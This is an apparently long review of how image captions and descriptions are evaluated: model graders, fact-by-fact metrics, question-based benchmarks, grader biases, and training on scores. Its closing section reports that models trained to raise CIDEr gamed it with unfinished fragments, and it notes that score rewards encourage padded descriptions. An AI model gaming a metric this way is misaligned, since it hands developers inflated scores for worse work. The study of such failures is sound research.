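Lee and colleagues' metric, FLEUR, gives a VLM the picture and the candidate without any references. It scored the surfer caption 0.80 and the skier caption 0.27. RefFLEUR adds the references to FLEUR's prompt. In VisCE2, by Maeda and colleagues, the VLM first lists the objects in the picture, their attributes and their relations, then uses the list and the picture to score the candidate from 0 to 100.

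A grader that receives the picture can still overlook things in it. On the captions that Kasai and colleagues' raters scored, VisCE2 had a correlation of 0.54 with human precision scores but only 0.08 with recall scores. With GPT-4V as the VLM, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.06. Even CLIPScore reached 0.27 on recall. Maeda and colleagues suggest that the recall correlation is low because their list gives minor objects the same weight as important ones, but that can't fully explain the result, since the same VLM did no better without the list. The task may contribute, because the VLM has to rate how accurately the caption describes the picture. The VLM may also miss an object itself, and then it can't tell that the caption left it out.

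### One grading call, step by step

FLEUR produces a score in four steps:

1. The prompt asks the VLM to rate the caption from 0.0 to 1.0 and to print only the number.
2. The prompt defines the two ends of the scale. At 0.0 the caption does not describe the image at all, and at 1.0 it describes it accurately and clearly.
3. The VLM writes its score one digit at a time, choosing the most probable digit for each place.
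4. FLEUR replaces each digit with an average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities.

If p(i) is the probability of digit i in the first decimal place and q(i) is its probability in the second, then

FLEUR = 0.1 × Σ i × p(i) + 0.01 × Σ i × q(i)

In the paper's worked example, the VLM output a score of 0.85. For the first decimal place, it assigned probabilities of 0.38 to 8, 0.28 to 9 and 0.21 to 7. Averaging over the possible digits in both decimal places, weighted by probability, gives a score of about 0.81.

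The averaging matters because VLMs tend to give the same few scores, which leaves many captions tied. InstructBLIP, for example, gave 0.5 to about 99% of the captions in Flickr8k-Expert. Two captions with the same written score usually have slightly different probabilities, so the average can separate them. Averaging raised FLEUR's agreement with people on Pascal50S from 65.1% to 83.2%.

A user can then ask the VLM to explain its score, but the explanation may simply justify that score. One caption wrongly described a woman as wearing a blue headscarf and a blue sweater. After a score of 0.75, the VLM's explanation was that the caption described her clothes accurately, but after FLEUR's averaged score of 0.59, its explanation was that she was wearing neither item.

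In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives the picture, two candidate descriptions and the criteria, and picks a winner. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses correctness, completeness, clarity and the absence of hallucinations as criteria, and requires the grader to give a brief reason. Researchers often repeat the call with the candidates in the opposite order. They count a description as the winner if the grader picks it both times, and can record a tie if the grader picks the same position both times.

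### Paintings, doodles and infographics

Most evidence about caption metrics comes from photographs. *DISCODE* (Inoue, Goto and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCEval, a test with 1,000 pictures of each of six kinds. Four VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the captions. Three annotators chose the better of two captions for each picture, and the researchers replaced any picture on which the annotators did not reach a consensus. The table shows how often some metrics chose the same caption as the annotators.

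| Metric | Photographs | Paintings | Sketches | Doodles | Clip art | Infographics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 66.7% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 62.8% | 64.5% | 60.2% | 64.6% |
| CLIPScore | 79.2% | 78.0% | 78.3% | 75.4% | 73.9% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| FLEUR, original | 84.7% | 83.6% | 80.4% | 45.6% | 79.9% | 86.0% | 76.7% |
| FLEUR with a larger VLM | 86.9% | 84.3% | 83.1% | 76.3% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
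| G-VEval (GPT-4o) | 86.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| DISCODE | 87.8% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 78.5% | 83.5% | 82.8% | 83.6% |

The model graders' lead over CLIPScore is largest on infographics, which a grader often has to read to understand. Good results on photographs don't guarantee good results on other kinds of images. The original FLEUR agreed with people on 84.7% of the photographs but did worse than guessing on doodles.

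These figures probably overstate how well the graders would do on closer decisions, because the test leaves out pictures the annotators disagreed on. The captions are also short, averaging about 14 words. CIDEr had only one reference per picture, which put it at a disadvantage.

DISCODE changes the averaging step by shifting the probabilities towards a bell curve around the written score, because Inoue and colleagues noticed that VLMs often give the digit 0 too much probability. Most of the benefit comes from ordinary averaging, which raised the larger VLM's agreement with people on MCEval from 61.6% with written scores to 82.5%. DISCODE added another 1.1 points. It needs access to the VLM's internal calculations, which companies do not provide for models such as GPT-4o.

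### How many planted errors do graders miss?

A grader can agree with people overall and still miss particular errors. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* by planting errors in answers to 600 prompts about pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a good answer to each prompt, then produced altered versions, for example by changing a dalmatian to a labrador. People checked every altered answer and labelled some edits harmless because the changes did not deserve a lower score.

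The graders were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. What counted as a miss depended on the method:

- When grading one answer at a time, a grader missed an error if its score for the altered answer was the same as for the original.
- When comparing the two answers, it missed an error if it did not choose the original.
- When it had the original as a reference, it missed an error if it gave the altered answer full marks.

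The table gives the range across the four graders. The last column applies the same measure to the harmless edits.

| Method | Errors missed | Harmless edits with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, simple prompt | 32–44% | 43–50% |
| One answer, general rubric | 37–48% | 42–48% |
| One answer, separate scores for several qualities | 25–33% | 26–43% |
| Two answers, simple prompt | 13–23% | 13–18% |
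| Two answers, separate verdicts on several qualities | 12–16% | 12–22% |
| One answer, with the original as reference | 15–22% | 17–26% |

With a simple prompt, even the best grader gave the same score to the true and false versions about a third of the time. Graders missed far fewer errors when they compared two answers, which is the method Khan and colleagues recommend.

The last column makes the advantage of comparing answers less certain. A good grader should have a low figure for errors and a high one for harmless edits, but for comparisons the two are almost the same, because the graders chose the original over a harmless edit about as often as over one that introduced an error. Some of the harmless edits may have made the answer slightly worse, since each began as an attempt to plant an error. Even so, a preference for the original is weak evidence that a grader checked the altered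 detail against the picture.

The results with a reference also depend on wording, because the altered answer matched the reference word for word except for the error. When the researchers used a newly generated correct answer as the reference, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. Gemini had the lowest miss rate in most pairwise tests, but it had written the answers, which may have helped it.

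A higher reasoning setting helped when graders scored one answer at a time but generally made pairwise comparisons worse. Graders also sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score. The graders were leading models in early 2026, and newer ones may miss fewer errors.

### Do graders favour their own captions?

A model that gives its own captions high scores may be biased, or its captions may be better. To separate these possibilities, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that different graders gave the same captions. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 pictures. All twelve then graded all 54,000 captions, once with human references and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores.

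The researchers first adjusted for how strict each grader was and how widely its scores varied. They then measured how far each model's adjusted average score for its own captions was from the twelve graders' mean for those captions:

self-preference = (the model's score − the graders' mean) / standard deviation of the graders' scores

All twelve models had positive self-preference, both with and without references. If each result were equally likely to be positive or negative, all twelve would be positive about one time in 4,000. Without references, self-preference was 1.08 for GPT-4o, 1.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible value with twelve graders is about 3.3, reached only if the other eleven give identical adjusted scores. InternVL was therefore almost alone in rating its own captions so highly.

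These numbers don't measure how many points a model gains by grading itself. If the other graders agree closely, even a one-point difference out of 100 could give a high value. The experiment is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence about how often it would change a ranking.

Related models sometimes favoured one another too. Four models based on the Qwen language model gave one another's captions twelve scores, nine of which were above the graders' average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which reused some of its components or training data. Choosing a grader from another company may therefore not prevent this bias if the models share a common source.

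Some of this may happen because a model misreads an image the same way when grading as when captioning, rather than because it prefers familiar wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a stack of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most other graders gave the caption less than their usual score, while Gemini gave it full marks. Comparing scores can't distinguish a repeated misreading from favouritism, but either would inflate the model's results.

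### Detail, length, position and fluency

Graders may also rely on the text instead of checking the picture. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this by removing the picture. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a collection of human choices between two answers, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. On VL-RewardBench, a harder collection, it fell from 61.1% to 57.9%.

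To find out what the graders were relying on, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without the picture, which answer in each pair was more informative. People had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs. When grading with the picture, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of those pairs, but on only 26.3% of the pairs where people had preferred the less informative answer. Always choosing the more informative answer would have matched people's choices 68% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o's grades did.

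In one example, the grader compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer said the picture didn't show the name, while the other invented a name and said it was carved on a bench. The grader chose the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that the name was not visible, so the error came from how it compared the answers rather than from an inability to read the picture.

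Length explains only part of this. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between GPT-4o's two agreement rates shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Some of the remaining gap may not be bias, since pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer could be harder to judge.

Newer models do better on such tests. Laskar and colleagues translated VL-RewardBench into 24 languages and tested 22 graders on it. GPT-5 chose the right answer in 81.7% of the English pairs and averaged 81.3% across all the languages. It was right in 83.6% of the pairs about hallucinations but only 60.9% of those with general instructions, which are closer to requests for open-ended descriptions. GPT-5's scores are only roughly comparable with GPT-4o's 61.1%, because Zou and colleagues had corrected some of the human labels.

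The effect of length alone also varies between models. *PRIMEAPE*, a November 2026 test of graders in four languages, reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them slightly less. Correcting every grader by the same amount for length would therefore make some of them worse.

The order of the answers can matter even more. In *PRIMEAPE*, graders judging overall quality chose the first position regardless of which answer was there in 16.4% of comparisons, and the second in 5.4%. Laskar and colleagues measured how much a grader's accuracy changed when they swapped the two answers. On the translated VL-RewardBench, accuracy changed by 5.6 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 55.9 points for the much smaller InternVL-3.5-2B. On questions about charts, the changes were only 1.3 and 5.9 points, so a grader that is stable on one task may be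 unstable on another.

There is less evidence about fluency. Koyama and colleagues suspect that graders give higher scores to text they would be likely to generate, as earlier research found for language models. Lee and colleagues found that FLEUR scored captions from its own VLM 0.1 higher on average than human references. The VLM's captions often included more detail, such as a bird's colour and species, so this difference combines the effects of style and content. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to reword descriptions without changing their claims.

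### Which remedies help?

Researchers have tried to fix these problems by changing the prompt, adding a reference, training the grader or combining several graders. The table shows measured results. Lower figures are better for the first two remedies, and higher figures are better for the rest.

| Remedy | Tested by | Grader and measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | Khan and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, errors missed | 32.3% | 36.6% |
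| Separate scores for several qualities | Khan and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, errors missed | 32.3% | 27.8% |
| Grader's own answer as a reference | Zou and colleagues | GPT-4o, agreement with people | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Corrected version of both candidates as a reference | Zou and colleagues | GPT-4o, agreement with people | 66.5% | 75.8% |
| Brief reason with each choice | Laskar and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, right choices | about 58% | 62% |
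| Training on preference labels | Laskar and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, right choices | about 58% | about 72% |
| Five graders instead of GPT-4o alone | Koyama and colleagues | tau-b with human ratings, times 100 | 56.1 | 56.4 |

**Swapping the order** of the answers keeps a model from gaining an advantage by always coming first, but it doesn't make the grader better at judging answers. If a grader chooses the first answer in both orders, the researcher learns that its choice was unreliable but not which answer is better. Swapping also doubles the number of calls to the grader.

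**Rubrics** help only if they direct the grader to something relevant. A general rubric made Gemini miss more errors, while separate scores for several qualities made it miss fewer. Part of that improvement may come from having more scores that can change, since Gemini's results also changed for 64.0% of the harmless edits, up from 56.6%. A rubric written for one question can be more specific. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5-Mini to check answers to visual questions against lists of one to five requirements, such as giving the right name for a sea creature. The paper cites research in favour of such lists, but it is unclear how much they help with open-ended descriptions, where someone must first decide what to include.

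References work best when they cover what the candidates mention. When GPT-4o wrote its own answer first and used it as a reference, it was more likely to reject false details, but it also rejected true ones that its answer lacked. In BIRCH, a method from Zou and colleagues, the grader avoids this by writing the reference after reading the candidates. It corrects both candidates against the picture, removes unsupported claims, merges what remains, and then compares each candidate with the merged text.

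BIRCH raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 26.3% to 45.3% in the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, but GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of them. Agreement rose slightly in the other pairs. A grader that fails to detect a false claim may also copy it into the merged text. In a test with another model, BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison.

Human references have a less predictable effect on self-preference. They reduced it from 1.08 to 0.55 for GPT-4o but raised it from 1.84 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Koyama and colleagues conclude that references given to a grader need careful design.

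Combining several graders reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each miss 20% of errors, a majority vote misses 10.4% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when they all miss the same errors. In results that Maeda and colleagues cite, CLAIR's tau on Flickr8k-Expert was 56.2 with the language model Claude alone and 62.7 with Claude and two other language models combined.

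Koyama and colleagues' combined grader, Pomms, also uses human ratings. They fitted the weight of each model's score to about 26,000 ratings, then used separate ratings to choose which models to include. The five-model version scored InternVL's captions 0.34 standard deviations above the graders' average, compared with 3.03 when InternVL graded itself. Pomms scored all twelve models' captions closer to the average than the models scored their own. Its agreement with people barely changed on one collection, as the table shows, and fell from 61.5 to 59.0 on Flickr8k-Expert. Combining graders therefore made the scores fairer but not clearly more accurate, and it took five models to score each caption.

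**Training on human choices** gave the largest gain in the table. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on labels from a separate collection of paired answers, which improved it by 14 points over the same model without training or reasons. But a grader trained this way may not work well on new material. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a VLM that other researchers had trained specifically for grading, chose correctly only 49.5% of the time on the same test, no better than guessing.

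## Does checking a description fact by fact work better?

A grader that reads a whole description at once can miss an error, or mention it without lowering the score. Fact-by-fact methods break a text into small claims or questions, have a model judge each one, and combine the results into a score. The best of these methods agrees with human raters on artworks more closely than graders that give one overall score, but on everyday photographs it picks the description people prefer barely more often than a word count does.

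In the doughnut example, such a check would lower the score and identify the invented milkshake as the problem. Some methods check the claims against a reference description. Others start with questions about the picture and have a language model answer them using only the candidate description.

### Comparing claims with a reference

In 2024, Dong and colleagues introduced CAPTURE, which applies an approach like SPICE's to detailed descriptions. Ananthram and colleagues point out that CAPTURE, like SPICE, fails to track which object a detail belongs to.

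Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, proposed DCScore, which checks the claims against the picture as well:

1. People split the reference into its smallest self-contained claims, and a language model does the same for the candidate.
2. A language model decides which of the candidate's claims the reference states or implies.
3. GPT-4o looks at the picture and answers yes or no to whether each of the candidate's claims is correct.

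If "extra" stands for the number of true claims that the reference lacks, the scores are

precision = true claims / all claims in the candidate

recall = (claims that match the reference + extra) / (claims in the reference + extra)

DCScore combines precision and recall with the same formula as SPICE, once for all claims and once for only those that describe the picture, then averages the two results. Mentioning a green jacket that the reference writer ignored now raises the candidate's score, and inventing a milkshake still lowers it.

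On 500 model-written descriptions, DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for FLEUR, 0.35 for CAPTURE and 0.05 for CIDEr. FaithScore, which checks claims for hallucinations but ignores omissions, reached only 0.19. The paper has the placeholder "X" in place of the number of raters, so it is hard to judge how reliable the ratings are.

When Ye and colleagues replaced the references with short COCO-style captions, the correlation fell to 0.55. This was still above FLEUR's, presumably because GPT-4o could confirm details in the picture that the captions lacked. With references written by GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.65, almost as high as with human-written ones.

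### How PoSh works

PoSh, the metric that Ananthram and colleagues designed for long descriptions, has three steps:

1. Software turns the candidate and the reference into scene graphs. It works out the grammar of each sentence, then links phrases that refer to the same thing, so that "a man" in one sentence and "he" in the next become one object with all its details.
2. A language model, Qwen3-14B, checks every object, attribute and relation in each graph against the other text. It rates each from 1 (absent) to 5 (explicit), and PoSh averages the possible ratings by their probability, much as FLEUR does.
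3. PoSh averages the ratings. The candidate's elements, checked against the reference, give a score for mistakes. The reference's elements, checked against the candidate, give a score for omissions.

The second step is the hardest, because a question about "the man" is useless if there are three men. PoSh tries phrases that could identify one figure, such as "woman in white", and uses the simplest one that the language model finds in the other text. In the earlier example of the two men, it could check whether the other text describes the man in the white cloth as pouring water, which SPICE can't do. Using questions also allows the two texts to divide the scene differently. If the reference mentions a "trio", a candidate that describes the three figures one by one isn't penalized.

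PoSh never uses the picture, so it still treats a true detail that the reference lacks as a mistake.

The table shows how well several metrics matched the art history students' comparisons in DOCENT. The first three columns of results are Spearman correlations, and the last is the share of comparisons in which the metric's result matched the students' choice. LLaVA-Critic here is a 72-billion-parameter version of the trained grader.

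| Metric | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality | Same choice, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 0.259 | 0.447 | 0.453 | 56.0% |
| SPICE | 0.308 | 0.464 | 0.458 | 58.5% |
| DCScore | 0.541 | 0.395 | 0.471 | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o, with image and reference | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.510 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5, with reference only | 0.511 | 0.421 | 0.540 | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic, with image and reference | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.546 | 66.8% |
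| PoSh | 0.519 | 0.581 | 0.599 | 70.7% |

PoSh leads on overall quality with 0.599, mainly because it detects omissions much better than the other metrics. All the metrics in the table used the museum's text, which the students had also seen, so access to that text doesn't explain PoSh's lead.

DCScore is the best metric at grading mistakes but among the worst at grading omissions. Ananthram and colleagues attribute the weakness on omissions to GPT-4o's failure to extract and check every detail in the long references. The recall formula may also contribute, since it lets extra true details make up for missing ones, while the students marked only the details in the museum's text that a description left out.

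The results on CapArena's everyday photographs are less impressive. PoSh's choice matched people's in 59.2% of comparisons, against 58.7% for always choosing the longer description and 64.0% for LLaVA-Critic. PoSh was much better than length at ranking models, with a correlation of 0.931 against 0.710, but LLaVA-Critic reached 0.987.

A fact-by-fact metric should also show where the errors are. Ananthram and colleagues compared the words that PoSh flagged with the words that students had marked, using F1, which combines precision and recall. For omissions, PoSh scored 0.680 and random flagging 0.499. For mistakes, PoSh scored only 0.580 and random flagging 0.503, even with the most favourable threshold. A developer could use PoSh to find out what a model tends to leave out, but it isn't reliable enough to pick out individual false statements.

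Splitting a text into claims doesn't guarantee good results. Davidsonian Scene Graph, a method for checking generated images against short prompts, has a model answer one question about the picture for each claim. When Ananthram and colleagues applied it to DOCENT, the method's scores barely correlated with the students' judgements.

### Where long descriptions go wrong

Once a program has judged each claim, it can also record where in the text the problems occur. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, from October 2026, does this for six VLMs and 198 photographs with detailed human references. A language model split each reference into claims. A second model decided whether each description supported, contradicted or omitted each claim, and quoted the relevant words. The researchers then divided every description into quarters and sorted its sentences into three groups:

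- A sentence is *supported* if it backs up at least one claim from the reference.
- It is *contradicted* if it only conflicts with claims.
- It is *generic* if it has no bearing on any claim.

The table gives the average for the six models, with more weight on sentences that concern many claims or fine visual details.

| Part of the description | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
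| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Second quarter | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

For all six models, contradictions are most common in the middle of a description. The researchers suggest that descriptions usually start with large, obvious things before moving on to small objects, attributes and relations, which are easier to get wrong. In three of the six models, the last quarter had fewer contradictions than the first. Generic text increases at the end, where models tend to add remarks about the atmosphere. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which the researchers tested separately, also became more generic towards the end, by 13 and 12 percentage points.

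A "generic" sentence could be a true detail that the reference writer left out. To see how often this happened, two volunteers compared about 100 generic sentences from the ends of one model's descriptions with the pictures. Of these sentences, 88% were filler, 8% were correct details missing from the reference and 4% were false.

The volunteers also checked 150 of the six models' sentences that contradicted the reference. Of these, 139 (92.7%) conflicted with the picture, three were correct, and eight were ambiguous. A sentence that contradicts a careful reference is therefore usually wrong, which supports using references to catch contradictions.

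This audit didn't measure how many errors the procedure missed. If a reference doesn't mention the boy's drink, a sentence that invents a milkshake doesn't contradict the reference and would count as generic. The volunteers were also friends and other personal contacts of the researchers, although they didn't know which model had written each sentence.

For comparison, the researchers ran the human references through the same procedure and found almost no contradictions and no increase in generic text at the end. But the claims came from those same references, so the references were bound to support them. The result doesn't show how a second person's description of the same picture would do.

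### Asking questions about the picture

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automates the test in which people answer questions about a picture using only its description. A language model, called the *reader*, answers instead of people. The test has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, including photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots.

Most questions include the option "Cannot answer from the caption". A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, while "cannot answer" scores

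1 / (number of other options) + 0.05

With four other options this is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 a random guess would score on average. A description therefore loses less by leaving something out than by misleading the reader.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 percentage points apart when they answered questions from the pictures, but 17.2 points apart when the reader answered from their descriptions. A model can evidently find a detail when asked about it but leave it out of a description, so the test measures something that ordinary visual questions do not.

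*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) uses more questions about each picture and ties each question to a particular part of it. Software divides each of 346 images into regions, including background such as sky and walls. Gemini-3.1-Pro writes structured notes on every region, then it and GPT-5.5 write questions from the notes. After removing duplicates and having people check the rest, the team had 25,650 questions, about 74 per image. Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option for "not mentioned".

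The fifth option makes it possible to divide the score into two parts. If there are M questions, and the reader chooses "not mentioned" for U of them and answers C correctly, then

C / M = C / (M − U) × (M − U) / M

or, in words,

overall accuracy = accuracy on answered questions × coverage

For Gemini-3.1-Pro this gives 93.27% × 73.68% = 68.72%, and for GPT-4o it gives 94.46% × 36.43% = 34.41%. Gemini's overall accuracy is about twice GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o is slightly more accurate on answered questions. The table shows the same results per 100 questions, along with those of three other models.

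| Model | Right | Wrong | Not mentioned | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.7 | 5.0 | 26.3 | 561 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1 | 4.6 | 32.4 | 433 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4 | 3.9 | 41.7 | 349 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5 | 3.1 | 49.5 | 222 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 2.0 | 63.6 | 173 |

GPT-4o lost about 64 points for leaving facts out and only two for getting them wrong. A developer who saw only its overall score might try to make it more accurate, when it mainly needed to write more. The same is true of the other models, since all 13 were between 92.7% and 94.5% accurate on the questions they answered. CapProbe therefore ranks them almost entirely by coverage.

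Accuracy on answered questions does not measure hallucination, however. CapProbe's questions are about regions that are in the picture, so none would cover the invented milkshake. The milkshake would affect the score only if it led the reader to a wrong answer about something else. CaptionQA covers this better because some of its questions are about plausible objects that are absent. The reader can also make mistakes, such as choosing "not mentioned" when the description contains the answer, so Huang and colleagues call the division between silence and error a proxy.

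### When the question writers are also contestants

GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini wrote CaptionQA's questions, and GPT-5 then came first with the default prompt, scoring 90.3% to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 89.6%. Gemini-3.1-Pro helped write CapProbe's questions and came first on that benchmark by almost six points.

A model that writes the questions could have an advantage even if every question is fair. Suppose a picture contains 100 details, and models A and B each independently detect 60 of them. If A writes a question about every detail it detects, and both models include everything they detect in their descriptions, A's description will answer every question, while B's will answer only about 60% of them.

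Human checking doesn't remove this advantage. CapProbe's annotators spent 200 hours on 26,062 questions, or about 28 seconds each. They could accept, edit or delete questions, but their task did not include adding any about things the models had missed.

The results don't prove that the advantage was large. GPT-5.5 also wrote questions for CapProbe and finished second from last, though its short descriptions may have hidden any benefit. Huang and colleagues say Gemini's lead may partly reflect how they built the test, and suggest repeating it with questions from other sources.

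Another solution is to have people write the checklist. For *CAPEval* (2026), annotators wrote a comprehensive description of each of 300 images and split it into facts, 14,965 in total. This ensures that no model is graded on a checklist it wrote, but the checklist can contain only what the annotators thought to mention. *AVCap* (2026), a test for descriptions of videos with sound, combines the two approaches by drawing 20 questions from a human-checked reference for each video.

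### How much is each fact worth?

PoSh and DCScore give every claim the same weight, and CapProbe does the same with questions. If a description makes 40 claims and one is false, its precision is 97.5% whether the error is about the colour of a napkin or who is holding a knife. CapProbe has nearly 14 questions per region on average, so a wall in the background can affect the score as much as the person in front of it.

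One fact can also count several times. In an example from *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, a model misread the title on a *Cruis'n World* arcade machine as "Crashin' World", then speculated that the game was a version of *Crash Bandicoot*. A list of the model's claims would contain at least two errors, though both came from one misreading.

Someone has to decide what matters when facts are weighted unequally. In the position study, an object has a weight of 1, a relation 1.5 and a visual detail such as colour 2, so a car's colour counts twice as much as the car. With these weights, 32% of the last quarter of Qwen3-VL-4B's descriptions was generic, compared with 41% without them, but the overall pattern of errors in the middle and generic text at the end was the same.

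In CaptionQA, a fact's importance depends instead on what the description is for. The benchmark lists the kinds of information that each type of image should provide, such as product details for a shopping page, with questions generated for each kind. This is a reasonable way to test descriptions for a known purpose, but a different purpose would need a new list.

### Do longer descriptions win?

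DCScore's recall rises when a description adds true details, even trivial ones. If a reference has 20 claims and a candidate matches 10 of them, its recall is 50%. Adding 30 correct but unimportant claims raises its recall to (10 + 30) / (20 + 30), or 80%, although it still omits half of the reference. If the original candidate also had two false claims, the same additions raise its precision from 10/12 (83%) to 40/42 (95%). Developers also use such scores as training rewards, which encourages padded descriptions.

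Longer descriptions also tend to score higher on CapProbe. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between description length and overall accuracy is about 0.86, based on the published averages. Some of this is legitimate, since a longer text can answer more questions. But models can also score differently at the same length. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-397B both averaged 409 tokens, yet Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.1% and Qwen3.5-397B scored 61.9%.

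To account for length, Huang and colleagues also report *density*, a model's accuracy per thousand tokens. GPT-4o, which came last in overall accuracy, has the highest average density per image. This is unsurprising, because a description's first few sentences usually cover the facts that are easiest to mention. The models rank very differently on the two scores, so a user still has to decide how much length is acceptable.

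On CaptionQA, the benefit of length levels off. Yang and colleagues tried several prompts on each model and found that moving from very short captions to descriptions of about 317 words raised scores by 33.8 points on average, while extending them to 471 words added only 0.35 points. A prompt that listed the categories to cover produced even longer descriptions but lower scores, because models tended to fill in the list as if it were a form.

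### The model that reads the description

Huang and colleagues had three language models answer CapProbe's questions from the same descriptions:

| Source of the descriptions | Qwen3-8B as reader | Qwen3-32B as reader | Llama-3.1-8B as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 43.3% | 68.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.5% | 63.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.1% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

Gemini's score varies by 35 points depending on the reader, although its descriptions are identical, so scores from different readers can't be compared. The order of the models stays the same, which is reassuring for comparisons that use a single reader, but the test covers only the top three models.

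Huang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how readily a reader chooses "not mentioned". Random guessing on the questions Qwen3-32B left unanswered would recover a quarter of those 26.3 points, raising the score for Gemini's descriptions to about 75%. Llama's 78% is higher still, so Llama may have based some guesses on general knowledge or other parts of the description.

Yang and colleagues guarded against such guesses by removing questions that a language model could answer too often without the picture, a step that CapProbe's construction process does not include. They also tested possible readers by giving them no description. Qwen2.5-72B, the reader they chose, correctly replied 92.6% of the time that it could not answer. GPT-5 did slightly better but was about a hundred times slower.

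The position study's results depended less on the model doing the checking. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-V3.2, the two models agreed on 90% of the labels and gave similar results for each part of the description. This task may be more stable because the model only compares a text with a stated claim and has no missing answer to guess.

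## What happens when a model is trained to raise its score?

A flaw in a metric does limited harm if researchers use the metric only to report results. Suppose one in 100 of a model's captions contains a phrasing that the metric overrates. The model's average score is then slightly too high. If developers train the model to raise that score, the phrasing becomes more common. If each round of training multiplies the odds of such a caption by 1.5, most of the model's captions will contain the phrasing after 12 rounds.

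Training on a score is a form of *reinforcement learning*, and it repeats three steps:

1. The model writes one or more captions for a picture, choosing its words partly at random.
2. A program scores each caption.
3. The program adjusts the model so that captions scoring above a baseline become more likely and captions scoring below it become less likely.

If p(w) is the probability that the model writes caption w, r(w) is the caption's score and b is the baseline, then

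adjustment ∝ (r(w) − b) × ∇ log p(w)

where ∇ log p(w) is the change to the model that would raise the caption's log-probability fastest. In *supervised fine-tuning*, by contrast, the model learns to predict each next word of a reference text. It can pick up the reference writers' faults that way, but it doesn't search for weaknesses in a metric.

### Training on CIDEr

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, trained models directly to raise their CIDEr-D scores. They compared the score of a randomly sampled caption with that of the caption the model writes when it always picks the most probable next word. If the sampled caption scores 1.1 and the other scores 0.9, training makes the sampled caption more likely. They raised the best CIDEr score on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7. Some of that gain could come from other differences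 between the systems, but the training alone raised one of their simpler models from 94.0 to 106.3.

Training on CIDEr also raised BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Training on METEOR raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5 and BLEU-4 from 28.6 to 25.3.

The easiest way for a model to raise its CIDEr score was to leave sentences unfinished. In early training runs, most of the gains came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", despite CIDEr-D's protections against gaming. Rennie and colleagues solved this by counting the end of a sentence as a word, so that an unfinished caption had fewer matches with the reference captions.

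The training also made models more certain of their captions, including wrong ones. Before training on CIDEr, a group of four simpler models described a photograph of a red car in water as "a person on a boat in the water", with an average probability of about 43% per word. After the training, their first choice was "a man riding a boat in the water", at about 88% per word.

Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models with and without CIDEr training, using CHAIR to count captions that mention an absent object.

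| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, self-critical training | Captions with an invented object, ordinary | Captions with an invented object, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

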